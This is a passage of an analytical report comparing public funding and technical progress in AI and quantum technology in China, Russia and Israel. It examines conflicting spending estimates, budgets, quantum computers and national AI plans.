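The many citations of the $15 billion figure are not independent, so it looks better supported than it is. According to PostQuantum, ITIF and ECIPE both took the figure from McKinsey.

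MERICS (2024), a German research institute that specialises in China, tried to verify a figure of $150 billion but reports that it could not. It attributes to McKinsey this figure, which supposedly comes from an unpublished Chinese five-year plan for quantum technology. MERICS cites the McKinsey article that the 2022 chart accompanied, but the chart's figure is about a tenth as large. A misplaced decimal point would explain the difference. MERICS still gives "about USD 15 billion" as government spending in its summary.

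### The "$10 billion" laboratory

The programme's most famous project is the national laboratory for quantum information science in Hefei, founded in 2017. Its head is Pan Jianwei, a USTC physicist who earned a doctorate in Vienna and is China's best-known quantum researcher. English-language reports often put the laboratory's cost at $10 billion.

MERICS could confirm only an initial investment of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in its construction, and found no public figure for its operating budget. According to The Wire China, a provincial government release put the first phase of construction at less than $1 billion. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. and Chinese Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology* (2022) found $1.06 billion in Chinese-language news reports from 2017, but no mention of $10 billion. RAND suspects a translation error. Chinese counts large numbers in units of *yi*,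 or 100 million, so a billion dollars is "ten *yi*". A translator who mistakes *yi* for "billion" would turn $1 billion into $10 billion.

PostQuantum cites another explanation from ITIF, that the laboratory cost $1 billion and a separate $10 billion went to projects such as a quantum satellite and the Beijing–Shanghai communication line. These figures are hard to reconcile with what Chinese scientists have reported about nationwide spending.

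The Wire China suspects that the $10 billion figure for the laboratory has inflated the national totals too. Nobody outside McKinsey knows whether its $15.3 billion total includes that figure, but if it does, the corrected total is $6.3 billion, because the laboratory cost $1 billion.

### Estimates from inside the programme

Pan's own figures are far lower. In a 2019 article, which RAND treats as the most official estimate it could find, Pan and four colleagues put spending on quantum research at $98 million a year for 2011 to 2015 and $84 million a year from 2016. Including the smaller sums from earlier years, the total since 1998 is roughly $1 billion. The laboratory's start-up money alone would have used up that amount, so the figures may include research grants but not buildings.

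Other sources that RAND consulted gave figures very different from Pan's and from each other's. The US Congressional Research Service estimated $244 million for 2018 alone, and a newspaper in Anhui, Hefei's province, reported plans to give the laboratory $2.95 billion a year. RAND could not tell whether China was spending more or less than the US government, which then spent $450 million to $710 million a year. RAND's China specialists thought such contradictions normal, because the Chinese government often announces ambitious sums and then fails to reach them.

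Lu Chao-Yang, a USTC physicist who works closely with Pan, has disputed the $15 billion figure. PostQuantum quotes Lu telling *Foreign Policy* in 2023 that "the actual money is maybe 25 percent of that", or about $3.8 billion. Two years earlier, according to The Wire China, Lu told *New Scientist* that Google alone might be investing more than all of China, and that Chinese researchers were "still waiting for the real money". A scientist who wants a larger budget has a reason to call the present one small, and Lu may know little about provincial or military spending. But Lu's estimate is close to the $4 billion of "confirmed funding" that Optics & Photonics News, citing a 2023 market report, gave as the low end of its range for China. The high end was more than $17 billion.

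A newer count also suggests that much of the $15.3 billion was announced but never committed. The Quantum Insider's *How much are governments spending on quantum technology?* (2026) counts money as confirmed only once a government has assigned it to a named programme. By that definition, the whole Asia-Pacific region has $15.9 billion. If China had $15.3 billion of that, only $0.6 billion would be left for Japan, South Korea, India and Australia combined, while McKinsey's map shows $2.4 billion in announcements for South Korea alone.

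The Quantum Insider also lists about $138 billion of Chinese money as announced but not yet allocated. That is almost certainly the trillion-yuan target of the national venture fund, which invests in many technologies besides quantum. McKinsey left a $136 billion Chinese announcement out of its total because the connection with quantum was unclear. A table's figure for China can therefore be $15 billion or more than $150 billion, depending on whether its compiler counts this fund.

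The best supported of these figures for Chinese spending is about $4 billion by 2023. US agencies spent about as much on quantum research between fiscal 2020 and 2023, so the two governments may have been roughly level. However, the Chinese total probably covers more years and leaves out spending by the armed forces.

### Seven channels

PostQuantum sorts the money into seven channels. A single total is hard to calculate because some publish nothing and others overlap.

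| Channel | Example | Public figure | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National programmes | "Megaproject" for quantum communication and computing | None | Budget is secret |
| National laboratory | Construction in Hefei | 7bn yuan ($1bn) | Leaves out running costs |
| Provinces and cities | Anhui quantum fund, 2017 | $1.4bn | Announced; may overlap with national money |
| State-owned companies | China Telecom's quantum group, 2023 | 3bn yuan ($423m) | Company capital, outside research budgets |
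| State venture funds | Three regional funds, 2025 | 121.8bn yuan ($17.5bn) | Covers several other technologies |
| Private investors | Quantum start-ups, 2001–2022 | Under $500m | State funds often invest in the same rounds |
| Armed forces | Navigation and sensing research | None | Secret |

The national programmes are the oldest funding channel. CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* dates them from 2001, when a basic-research programme began funding a quantum laboratory in Hefei. The National Natural Science Foundation helped to fund about half of the Chinese quantum papers from 2011 to 2020 that RAND examined.

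State companies also invest in quantum technology, and a search of research budgets would miss that money. China Telecom, one of the three big state telephone companies, put 3 billion yuan into a quantum subsidiary in 2023. In 2024 it agreed to buy 23% of the shares and 41% of the voting rights in QuantumCTek, a USTC spin-off that makes equipment for quantum communication. Adding the subsidiary's capital to the price of the QuantumCTek shares could count the same money twice.

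The 121.8 billion yuan belongs to the three regional funds under the national venture fund. PostQuantum lists 29.6 billion for Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, 47.1 billion for the Yangtze Delta and 45 billion for the Greater Bay Area. The Chinese press has since put the Yangtze Delta fund at 55.1 billion. The funds list quantum among their priorities, but they also invest in AI, semiconductors and hydrogen energy, and they have not disclosed how much is for quantum. News reports have nonetheless called the whole amount "quantum-focused". *China's Quantum Flywheel* (Huber, 2026) reports that the national venture fund made its first direct quantum investment, in the Shanghai company TuringQ, only in April 2026.

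Companies' claims to work on quantum technology can be misleading. Pan has complained about companies that sell "quantum skin care". A Chinese business report in 2020 found more than 4,200 firms that claimed to work on quantum technology. RAND could identify 13 that seemed to do serious research, and estimated that Chinese universities had awarded only about 1,700 doctorates in the field.

### What changed in 2026

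The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March, lists quantum technology first among the "future industries" that the state wants to build. Cheung (2026) notes in *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs* that it is also listed second among eight frontier technologies in the plan's research agenda. The 2016–2020 plan mentioned quantum communication once. According to Huber, a quantum security researcher in Singapore, officials used to fund science and hope for products, but now they want industry to name the problems and scientists to solve them.

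One tool for this is open challenge bidding (*jiebang guashuai*). A ministry or company publishes a list of technical problems with measurable targets, which are much easier to check than a spending pledge. Several teams may take on the same problem, and those that win funding earn more if they deliver. Local governments have published their own lists, and the industry ministry issued 17 quantum challenges in early 2025. One, due in 2026, was a control system that could handle at least 1,000 qubits and respond in under a microsecond.

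Anhui is also trying to create demand. Its "Thousand Scenarios" scheme matches quantum companies with possible customers and aims for 1,000 applications by 2027 and 3,000 by 2030. Cheung argues that guaranteed early customers lower the risk for investors, though a quota may also produce applications that nobody needs.

Company financing changed most. The Chinese research firm Photon Box, whose data Huber uses, counted 44 deals in China in the first half of 2026, worth at least $1.536 billion. That was 30 times the amount in the first half of 2025, when Photon Box recorded eight deals. In the first half of 2026, American companies raised nearly $2 billion, and companies outside both countries raised about a third as much as Chinese companies.

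The 30-fold increase is so large mainly because the starting point was low, which works out at about $51 million. The comparison with the United States also seems to leave out stock-market listings, where American companies have raised most of their money. According to McKinsey, they raised $8.0 billion in 2025, about 60% of it on capital markets. McKinsey warns that its data on Chinese start-ups are limited.

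Some Chinese analysts prefer to compare their boom with the American market of 2022 and 2023, because they think China's quantum industry is two or three years behind. US venture investment averaged about $300 million a quarter in those years. Chinese investment averaged $768 million a quarter in early 2026, so Chinese companies are not short of money, even if they are at an earlier stage.

Estimates of first-quarter funding differ. MERICS's tracker, *Quantum*, gives 3.2 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, while Cheung gives 2.2 billion. Cheung's data seem to stop in mid-March, and QBoson, a Beijing maker of photonic computers, announced a funding round of 1 billion yuan at the end of March, which would explain the whole difference.

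State-owned companies and state funds dominated the largest rounds, so much of this "company financing" is public money too. A city investment company and an arm of a state-owned bank led QBoson's round. Private venture capital was most active in very young firms, and industrial groups, including the battery maker CATL and the carmaker Geely, also led or co-led rounds. The chairman of iFlytek, the speech-recognition company, admits he sees no clear path to a product but expects quantum computing to matter in five to ten years. iFlytek has promised not to set performance targets for its new quantum venture.

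Such patience is not typical. Huber told The Wire China that state funds tolerate little risk and may make founders personally liable. Wang found the same in Chinese venture deals generally.

Origin Quantum, a Hefei company that two USTC physicists founded in 2017, had raised nearly 3 billion yuan by June at a valuation of 21 billion, up from an estimated 6.9 billion nine months earlier. It plans to list on the stock exchange and build a pilot line for chips with 10,000 qubits. SpinQ, in Shenzhen, sells a toaster-sized two-qubit machine for teaching, mostly to universities abroad. Huber counts at least 28 Chinese start-ups that build quantum computers. Nine use superconducting circuits, nine use neutral atoms held in place by laser light, six use photons and four use trapped ions. Alibaba and Baidu, which might have led a private industry, closed their quantum laboratories around the end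 of 2023.

Six new funds that invest only in quantum technology appeared between January and June, with a combined size of about 3.4 billion yuan (roughly $500 million). That is a much safer estimate of new quantum funding than the 121.8 billion yuan figure.

Pan has called the boom a "carnival" of speculation and suggested that the state set up an independent centre to test companies' claims. As Huber notes, official statements on future industries warn against following trends blindly, yet at least 12 provinces have quantum plans, and four neutral-atom computer companies have started in Shanghai alone since 2025. Cheung doubts that the market can support so many clusters.

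### The communication network

China's clearest lead is in quantum communication. Pan's group and state agencies began a 2,000-kilometre fibre line from Beijing to Shanghai in 2013 and opened it in 2017. It has since grown into a national network with 145 backbone nodes. *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici, 2025), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, puts the network's length at more than 10,000 kilometres in 2025, while MERICS puts it at 12,000. No other country has a comparable network. In 2024 the leading projects in Europe and the United States were a city network around Geneva and a pilot between banks on the East Coast.

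The network distributes encryption keys as single particles of light, which an eavesdropper cannot measure without disturbing them. But fibre absorbs light, and engineers cannot amplify a quantum signal as they would an ordinary one. The Beijing–Shanghai line therefore has 32 relay stations, or about one every 65 kilometres. Each station, known as a "trusted node", decrypts the key and encrypts it again for the next stretch, so anyone who controls a station can read the key.

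Satellites avoid most of this loss because light travels much further through thin air and empty space. China launched Micius, the first quantum communication satellite, in 2016. The following year, scientists in Beijing and Vienna used it to encrypt a video call. A much smaller satellite, Jinan-1, followed in 2022 and has since linked Beijing with Stellenbosch in South Africa, nearly 13,000 kilometres away. Pan has announced another satellite, planned for a high orbit in about 2027, according to an earlier edition of MERICS's *Quantum*. Micius did not, however, remove the need to trust the relays on the ground. In early 2026, Pan's team reported running a stricter protocol over about 100 kilometres of fibre, one that keeps a key secure even if someone has tampered with the equipment at either end.

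The value of the lead is unclear. The US National Security Agency advises against quantum key distribution for national security systems, partly because it needs special equipment. In *The Chinese Industrial Base and Military Deployment of Quantum Technology*, Parker (2024) largely agreed and knew of no public evidence that the Chinese army uses the network. QuantumCTek, which makes the network's core equipment, had never made a profit when it listed in Shanghai in 2020. The United States is behind in this field partly because it has chosen to spend its money elsewhere.

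### The computers

USTC builds two families of quantum computers. One of them, Jiuzhang, uses photons. In 2020 it took 200 seconds to complete a task called boson sampling, in which photons pass through a network of optical parts and detectors record where they come out. Its makers estimated that a conventional supercomputer would need half a billion years. The result showed that a quantum machine could beat an ordinary one, but boson sampling has few uses and Jiuzhang cannot run most other programs.

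Zuchongzhi uses superconducting circuits, as Google's machines do, and is closer to a general-purpose computer. The first version, from 2021, had 62 qubits. Parker says its design closely resembled one that Google had published two years earlier, but stresses that there is no public evidence of improper copying. Zuchongzhi 3.0, with 105 qubits, followed in March 2025. USTC reported that it was a quadrillion times faster than the best supercomputer on a standard benchmark. Such benchmarks suit quantum machines and have no practical use in themselves. By October 2025 customers could use a commercial version over the internet.

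The most important result was the USTC team's below-threshold error correction on Zuchongzhi 3.2. Below the threshold, adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable, which any large, useful quantum computer will need. Google had achieved this about a year earlier with its Willow chip. Huber could not name another Chinese below-threshold result comparable with those of the Western companies Quantinuum, QuEra and IonQ, which use trapped ions or neutral atoms.

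Larger qubit counts mean less, because they don't measure error rates. In December 2024, China Telecom, QuantumCTek and the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced the Tianyan-504, which has 504 physical qubits, nearly five times as many as Zuchongzhi 3.0. The writer Brian Siegelwax tried Origin Quantum's 72-qubit Wukong and found that it had higher error rates and less well-connected qubits than other systems. The company reported 19.6 million visits from users in 139 countries, but Siegelwax found one person in the queue.

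China is also starting to sell its quantum computers. A China Mobile subsidiary has received a 100-qubit neutral-atom computer from Wuhan, and Pakistan has ordered another, according to Chinese media reports that Federici cites.

### Overtaking or lagging?

Those who expect China to overtake the United States point to its record in electric cars, batteries and solar panels. MERICS argued in 2024 that most of the remaining problems in quantum computing were matters of engineering and money, so China could win "simply by throwing resources at it". Huber thinks this may well work if the timing is right. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission goes further and assumes that China is hiding its most advanced work on machines that could break encryption. No public evidence can settle whether it is. China keeps its military programme secret, but USTC has published its main results,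 most of which have come after Google's.

In 2024 Parker described Chinese researchers as "impressively fast followers" who rarely led except in quantum communication. The United States led in almost every type of quantum computer, though China was close behind in superconducting machines. Federici adds that Chinese systems still rely heavily on imported components and that other laboratories have not replicated most of the reported results.

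The public results are consistent with China being behind but catching up in superconducting machines. Zuchongzhi appeared two years after the Google design it resembled, and Zuchongzhi 3.2 came about one year after Willow. Two intervals are weak evidence of a trend, and both are for superconducting circuits, where China has always been strongest. A below-threshold result from a Chinese machine that uses ions or neutral atoms would be better evidence of a general advance. Of the 28 hardware start-ups, 13 work on ions or neutral atoms, and several of them are less than two years old.

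## Russia's AI and quantum programmes in wartime

Russia's civilian spending on AI is small, and the main federal programme has its own budget line, so it is easier to follow than China's. Military spending on AI is hidden inside a largely secret defence budget, so the civilian budget may leave out the larger part of the Russian effort.

### A strategy on its third version

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019. Its goals for 2030 included better living standards, national security and "leading positions the world over" in AI, according to CSET's translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The drafters had some reasons for optimism, such as Russia's strong mathematics teaching and its pupils' success at international Olympiads. They also feared that a few foreign companies were raising barriers to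 newcomers, so they made "technological sovereignty" a principle, meaning that Russia should mainly use AI developed at home.

Putin's decree gave the government until 15 December 2019 to approve a federal project to carry out the strategy. It did so only in 2021, according to *National strategy*, a page on the National portal in the field of AI.

Putin updated Russia's national AI strategy in 2024, and on 26 November 2026 he proposed another update, looking ahead to 2036, as Коммерсантъ's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) reports. He used to say that whoever held a monopoly in AI would be "ruler of the world". According to РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), he now says that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, and that people and autonomous systems have to work together. Russia has no frontier model, which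 gives him a reason to play down their importance, though he may still be right.

The government has also changed who is in charge. In November 2025 Putin complained that the digital ministry's AI centre was too weak to manage the industry and called for a new headquarters that could set tasks and check results. He also wanted a national plan for deploying generative AI in every industry and region. The law firm KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025) links the plan to the strategy's target for AI to add a total of more than 11 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by 2030. A presidential commission on AI followed in 2026, and a formal order for the plan came in April.

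Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said on 8 October that the national AI adoption plan had about 170 measures with yearly indicators and that he expected the government to adopt it within a month, according to Вести's *Григоренко заявил, что нацплан по внедрению ИИ примут до конца месяца* (2026). On 24 November it was still a draft, according to РИА Новости's *В России подготовили проект национального плана внедрения ИИ в экономику* (2026). Коммерсантъ reported that Putin proposed two days later to "adjust" the plan, but the Chinese text of 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026) reported that he proposed to "approve" it. "Approve" fits better with a plan that had not yet been adopted.

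### What the federal government pays

The AI project approved in 2021 had 24.1 billion roubles of federal money over several years and 5.1 billion from other sources. The draft federal budget for 2027 to 2029 would give the project 8.7 billion roubles in 2027, 12.9 billion in 2028 and 13.6 billion in 2029, according to РИА Новости's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026). At the exchange rate of late November 2026, about 82 roubles to the dollar, the 2027 sum is worth $106 million. That is less than a twentieth of the narrowest official figure for US federal AI research in 2024, though the gap would be smaller at purchasing power parity.

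On 17 November, Ведомости's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026) reported that officials might raise the budget of the federal AI project by 60%, with priority for putting Russian models to use in industry. If the increase applied to all three years, the total would rise from 35.2 billion roubles to about 56 billion. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the federal budget in its second reading on 19 November, according to Государственная Дума's *Проект федерального бюджета на 2027–2029 годы принят во втором чтении*. The Duma's chairman stressed that the budget provided the money needed for the war.

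Much larger figures circulate, but most cover more than federal spending on AI. The AI project belongs to a national project called Data Economy, which may receive more than 470 billion roubles over the same three years, according to CNews' *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026). AI's share of that is about 7.5%. In early 2024 the press reported a plan to invest 146 billion roubles in AI by 2030. According to Daryo's *Russia allocates $1.6bn for AI development by 2030*, only 33 billion of that was to come from the federal budget, and the planners hoped outside investors would supply the rest.

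| Item | Period | Roubles | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI project, as approved in 2021 | Several years | 24.1bn | Planned federal money |
| Grants to seven AI research centres | 2025–26 | 4.7bn | Awards, within the federal AI project |
| Federal AI project, draft budget | 2027–29 | 35.2bn | Planned federal money |
| Data Economy national project | 2027–29 | Over 470bn | Planned; includes the AI project |
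| Tatarstan's AI programme | 2026–30 | 5bn | Planned regional money |
| AI spending by large companies | 2027 | 357bn | Forecast |
| Military spending | 2025 | About 16tn | Estimate of actual spending |

Вести reported a forecast of large companies' AI spending that is about 41 times the federal project's budget for the same year. Russian AI therefore depends mainly on what companies choose to buy and build. Some of those companies are state-owned, so public and private money are as hard to separate as in China.

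### The comparison with the war

Russia's federal government spent about 16 trillion roubles, or 7.5% of GDP, on the war and other military purposes in 2025, according to *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper 2026), a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The original AI project's entire multi-year budget of 24.1 billion roubles equals 0.15% of that, or about 13 hours of military spending at the 2025 rate.

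The government planned to cut military spending to 14.9 trillion roubles in 2026, partly because the defence ministry had saved money on weapons. Cooper expected officials to amend that figure, as they had twice in 2025. Even without a change, military spending in 2026 would be more than 1,700 times what Russia plans to give the AI project in 2027.

This comparison shows how the government ranks a civilian research programme against a war, but not how much Russia spends on AI, because some of the 16 trillion roubles also pays for AI. Nobody outside the government can say how much, since many defence budget lines are classified and no total for military AI is published. Even an open contract for drones would give a price per drone, without separating the cost of the target-recognition software from that of the motor and explosives. Military spending is also spread across the budget. After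 the June 2025 amendment, the "National defence" chapter held about 13.5 trillion roubles of the 15.9 trillion in total military expenditure, so Cooper had to find the other 2.4 trillion elsewhere in the budget.

If AI accounted for 1% of military spending, that would be 160 billion roubles a year, more than six times the original AI project's entire budget. If it accounted for 0.1%, that would be 16 billion, still nearly twice the AI project's budget for 2027. Both percentages are guesses, but at this scale a tiny change in the share of military spending that goes to AI would matter more than any change in the published AI budget.

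There is physical evidence that Russia has some undisclosed investment in military AI. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a captured Russian attack drone, the V2U, which used AI to find targets and carried an American Nvidia computing module. Such systems can also draw on civilian research. For example, university work on computer vision for inspecting roads may also help a drone recognise a lorry. Russia has passed some of its drone technology to Iran.

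### Sber, Yandex and the universities

Sber, the country's largest bank, is just over half state-owned and is at the centre of the civilian programme. According to Daryo, it drew up the 146-billion-rouble plan of 2024 and was expected to invest in it. Sber also hosts AI Journey, the yearly conference at which Putin announces changes to AI policy. The bank therefore helps to write the policy, pays for part of it and sells the resulting products. That probably speeds up decisions, but it leaves nobody with an obvious interest in reporting that a Sber product has failed.

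Some of the targets in the 2024 plan were very easy to meet. They included at least 85 lectures on AI for 85,000 students and 116 hackathons (short programming contests). A publicity campaign was supposed to reach 50 million people. The indicators for 2027 to 2030 should be more useful. Samusenko (2026), in *Григоренко: Национальный план по ИИ задает подход к внедрению технологии в РФ*, reports that officials previously counted pilot projects but now intend to measure the results of AI in each industry and region and name who is responsible.

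Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, is the other big developer. Its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors in 2024 and kept a data-centre business abroad, now called Nebius. Russia therefore lost some of the company's experience in building AI infrastructure.

Universities receive most of their AI money through competitions. In June 2025 the economic development ministry chose seven research centres. Each was to receive about 301 million roubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026, and industrial partners had to add at least 30% of the budget, according to Skoltech (2025), a Moscow technical university and one of the winners. The 2026 amount is worth roughly $4.6 million at the November 2026 exchange rate, which is enough to fund a good research group but far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

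Skoltech's own project suits a budget of that size. Its centre, with more than 300 researchers, engineers and graduate students, is building a set of AI agents to help engineers write and check design documents, with trials planned in the oil and gas industry. Ahead of those trials, the developers forecast that the system could halve software testing time and cut design costs by up to 30%.

Putin has also set a target of at least 450 papers at leading AI conferences by 2030. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said the centres funded in two earlier rounds already produced nearly half of Russia's AI research. Putin has since ordered officials to collect scientific data centrally for training Russian models and to give scientists access to those models by 1 March 2027, according to Профиль's *Путин поручил обеспечить сбор данных для обучения российских ИИ-моделей* (2026).

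### What a region does with a billion roubles a year

Tatarstan, an oil-producing republic on the Volga, plans to spend 5 billion roubles on AI between 2026 and 2030. That averages 1 billion a year, more than a tenth of the federal project's budget for 2027. According to *Ilya Nachvin*, a report in the local newspaper Realnoe Vremya on a briefing by the republic's digital minister, Tatarstan is buying AI servers for its own offices and will lease capacity to small companies that cannot afford them. It also plans to open two laboratories a year and start AI clubs in 100 schools.

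Most of the applications are modest and do not need a frontier model. Cameras on buses and street-sweeping vehicles check over 1,000 kilometres of road a day for potholes and broken lighting. Dairy farms use AI to manage milking and reduce udder infections. More than 4,000 people in 152 organisations use a writing and analysis tool made for municipal staff.

Nachvin also compared Russia's total investment in AI with that of other countries, putting it at 0.001% of GDP, "or less than $8 billion". These two figures do not match. Cooper's figures imply a GDP of about 213 trillion roubles in 2025, and 0.001% of that is 2.1 billion roubles, or about $27 million. Eight billion dollars would be about 0.3% of GDP. The percentage is almost certainly wrong, because the federal AI project alone exceeds it. The dollar figure is possible as an upper limit for the whole economy, since large companies may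 spend 357 billion roubles (about $4.3 billion) in 2027.

### How good the models are

Sber's main language model is GigaChat, and the bank also makes the image generator Kandinsky. In March 2025 Sber said that GigaChat 2 MAX was comparable on Russian-language tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been released ten months earlier. In November 2025 it published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with about 700 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model from scratch.

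Yandex disclosed in February 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Starting from existing weights saves most of the cost of basic training and lets the developer use its own compute for Russian text and the tasks its customers need.

There is little outside evidence of the quality of Sber's GigaChat. The best-known Russian-language benchmark, MERA, comes from an industry alliance that includes Sber and Yandex, so a high score on it is not fully independent evidence. It also tests Russian, in which a Russian developer should have an advantage. Stanford HAI's count of notable models provides a rough check from abroad. For 2025 it includes only about 15 from outside the United States and China, which rules out Russia as a large producer of notable models, though it doesn't measure GigaChat's quality.

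Russian developers do better when measured by number of users. In March 2026, a large venture capital fund listed Yandex's app among the world's ten most used AI applications and described Russia as a third pole of AI after the United States and China, according to Realnoe Vremya. The fund's analysts attributed this to sanctions, which had created a gap in the market that local products filled within two years. The app's number of users is therefore poor evidence of its quality, since its strongest competitors were absent.

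### Rosatom's quantum computers

The government divided quantum technology among state companies. Rosatom, which builds nuclear power stations and warheads, took quantum computing, and Russian Railways took quantum communication. Rosatom's first roadmap, covering 2020 to 2024, had about 24 billion roubles of public and company money (roughly $330 million at the time). The federal AI project received about the same amount for a much broader field. The best-supported estimate for China by 2023 is $4 billion, about twelve times the funding for Rosatom's roadmap.

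Russia's main target in quantum computing was a 50-qubit computer by the end of 2024. Progress was quick from a low starting point. Scientists showed Putin a 16-qubit machine in July 2023, and in 2024 they reached 50 qubits using trapped ytterbium ions. In late 2025 the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow reported 70 qubits with ions, and Moscow State University reported 72 with neutral rubidium atoms.

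Most ion computers use two states of each ion, so one ion is one qubit. The Lebedev team uses four states, which can store as much information as two qubits. Its 70-qubit computer therefore holds 35 ions, half as many as a two-state ion computer with the same qubit count, and its 50-qubit computer held 25. The technique is legitimate, and it makes some operations easier because both qubits are in the same particle.

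Error rates are the bigger weakness. The Lebedev team reported that two-qubit operations on its ion computer succeeded 96.1% of the time, and the Moscow State team reported 94% for its atom computer. A useful program needs many such operations in a row, and every one has to work. Ignoring all other errors, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is about 45% (0.961^20) on the ion computer and about 29% (0.94^20) on the atom computer.

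The Russian error rates of 3.9% and 6% are also too high for error correction, which requires rates below about 1% with the most common method. Google and USTC are already below that threshold, so on published results Russia is further behind both than its qubit counts suggest.

Rosatom's quantum programme now runs to 2030 and puts more emphasis on industrial uses. Reducing the two-qubit error rate to well under 1% by then would be a better sign of progress than adding more qubits.

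### Chips, people and interest rates

Russia cannot make advanced AI chips. TSMC stopped supplying Russian customers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and American rules forbid the sale of Nvidia's best products to Russia. Russian companies still obtain foreign chips through other countries, but in smaller numbers and at higher prices. Prime minister Mikhail Mishustin nevertheless said in November 2026 that Russia had the "full technological chain" for large generative models and could build them without borrowing open components, according to *Правительство Мишустина содействует развитию искусственного интеллекта* (Delyagin, 2026). Sber's account of GigaChat 3 Ultra supports the claim about open components, but the claim of a full chain is false if the chain includes chips.

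Russia is also short of specialists. The digital minister said at the end of 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year, roughly a tenth of the total. Those who stayed are expensive to hire, partly because the army and the arms factories have taken workers from the labour market. Unemployment was only 2.2% in mid-2025. Nachvin put Russia's share of the world's leading AI specialists at under 1%, compared with 47% for China and 18% for the United States.

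Borrowing has been expensive too. To control inflation caused largely by the war, the central bank held its key interest rate at 21% until June 2025 and had cut it to 18% by the end of July. A company that borrowed 10 billion roubles for a data centre at 20% would owe 2 billion a year in interest, while its chips lost value with each new generation. At 8%, which is within the central bank's forecast range for 2027, it would owe 800 million. The bank expected its rate to average 12% to 13% in 2026, so the pressure has probably eased. Putin still sees a need for public help. On 26 November he proposed building data centres through public-private partnerships and ordered the development of nuclear power stations for AI, according to Kommersant.

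### The case for applied and sovereign AI

Russian officials make two competing arguments. Nachvin argues for applied AI. Because Russia has neither trillions of dollars to invest nor half a million AI engineers, it should fine-tune and use open models published by others. On this view, most of the economic benefit comes from using AI widely, and a Tatar dairy farm gains nothing from having a Russian company train the underlying model.

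Putin said at the same November conference that Russia would keep prioritising its own foundation models, according to RT's *Путин: Россия продолжит делать ставку на развитие суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026). A draft AI law that has passed its first reading would give state support to "sovereign" and "national" models, Агентство «Москва» reports in *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ*. Russia has good reason to worry about depending on foreign suppliers, which have already cut it off from chips and software. Putin also fears that models with foreign values could shape how Russians think.

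The argument for applied AI is stronger on cost. The federal AI project's budget of 35 billion roubles over three years is about $430 million, or 0.15% of what American private investors put into AI in 2025 alone. A 60% increase cannot close that gap. Open-weight models also protect Russian users from being cut off.

If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing their weights, Russian companies could keep the models they had, but they would get no better ones and would fall behind. Sber's decision to train a large model itself makes sense as insurance against that, even if the model is worse than the Chinese ones. But Sber needs more chips to train each new generation of models, and Russia cannot make them.

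## Israel's national AI plan and quantum computer

Israel can buy the advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to Russia, and its technology companies are strong for a country of 10 million people. They raised about $15.6 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy from the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds industrial research. Foreign companies run more than 400 research centres in Israel.

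Public spending on AI has been much smaller and slower. Israel has had four national AI plans since 2019, according to *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* in the business newspaper Globes. Before 2026 the government had carried out only part of one of them, with a budget of about 1 billion shekels (about $330 million at the August 2026 rate of three shekels to the dollar). In June 2026 it set a target of 100,000 processors but has not published a budget for it.

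### The first billion shekels

In 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for a plan that would put Israel among the world's top five countries in core technologies. The project's two leaders, who had earlier designed a similar plan for cybersecurity, drew on hundreds of volunteer experts and recommended spending 10 billion shekels. No authorised government forum discussed their report, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the country's preparedness. A second committee, led by former Google Israel executive Orna Berry, recommended about 5 billion shekels in December 2020. The government approved a fifth of that amount in two phases.

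The first phase ran from 2021 to 2023. The comptroller compared the approved budget with the agreements that officials had signed by the end:

| First phase, 2021–23 | Approved (shekels) | Under signed agreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | 270m | 30m | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180m | 138m | 76% |
| Researchers and students | 62m | 34m | 55% |
| Whole phase | About 550m | 220m | 40% |

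These figures are commitments, so the amount paid out was even lower. Even the 76% for language processing includes a 37-million-shekel language-model contract that the defence ministry's research directorate signed on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. Supercomputing had the largest budget and the lowest share committed, partly because the same directorate had not set up the infrastructure it had promised its partners for training large models.

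The auditors blamed the lack of a single body in charge. A change of government in January 2023 had also halted a separate plan from the science ministry. The State Comptroller of Israel (2024) recommended a strategy with a responsible body for each measure, deadlines and a matching budget.

In February 2023, the government approved up to 500 million shekels for the second phase, but the ministries and agencies involved did not sign their agreement until September 2024, so the phase now runs to 2027. According to the Israel Innovation Authority (2024), the phase includes a national research institute, AI for public services, training for AI specialists in the army and recruitment of experts abroad.

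### The Nebius supercomputer

Nebius, which grew out of Yandex's business outside Russia, beat three other bidders in 2025 for the contract to build Israel's national supercomputer. The state is paying 160 million of the more than 500 million shekels invested, according to JNS's *Nebius to build Jewish state’s National AI Supercomputer*. The Innovation Authority's later strategy puts the public share at 150 million. The computer has about 4,000 Nvidia B200 processors and was running by January 2026. Until then, Israel had no supercomputer designed for AI, and companies trained their models on the global cloud, The Jerusalem Post reported.

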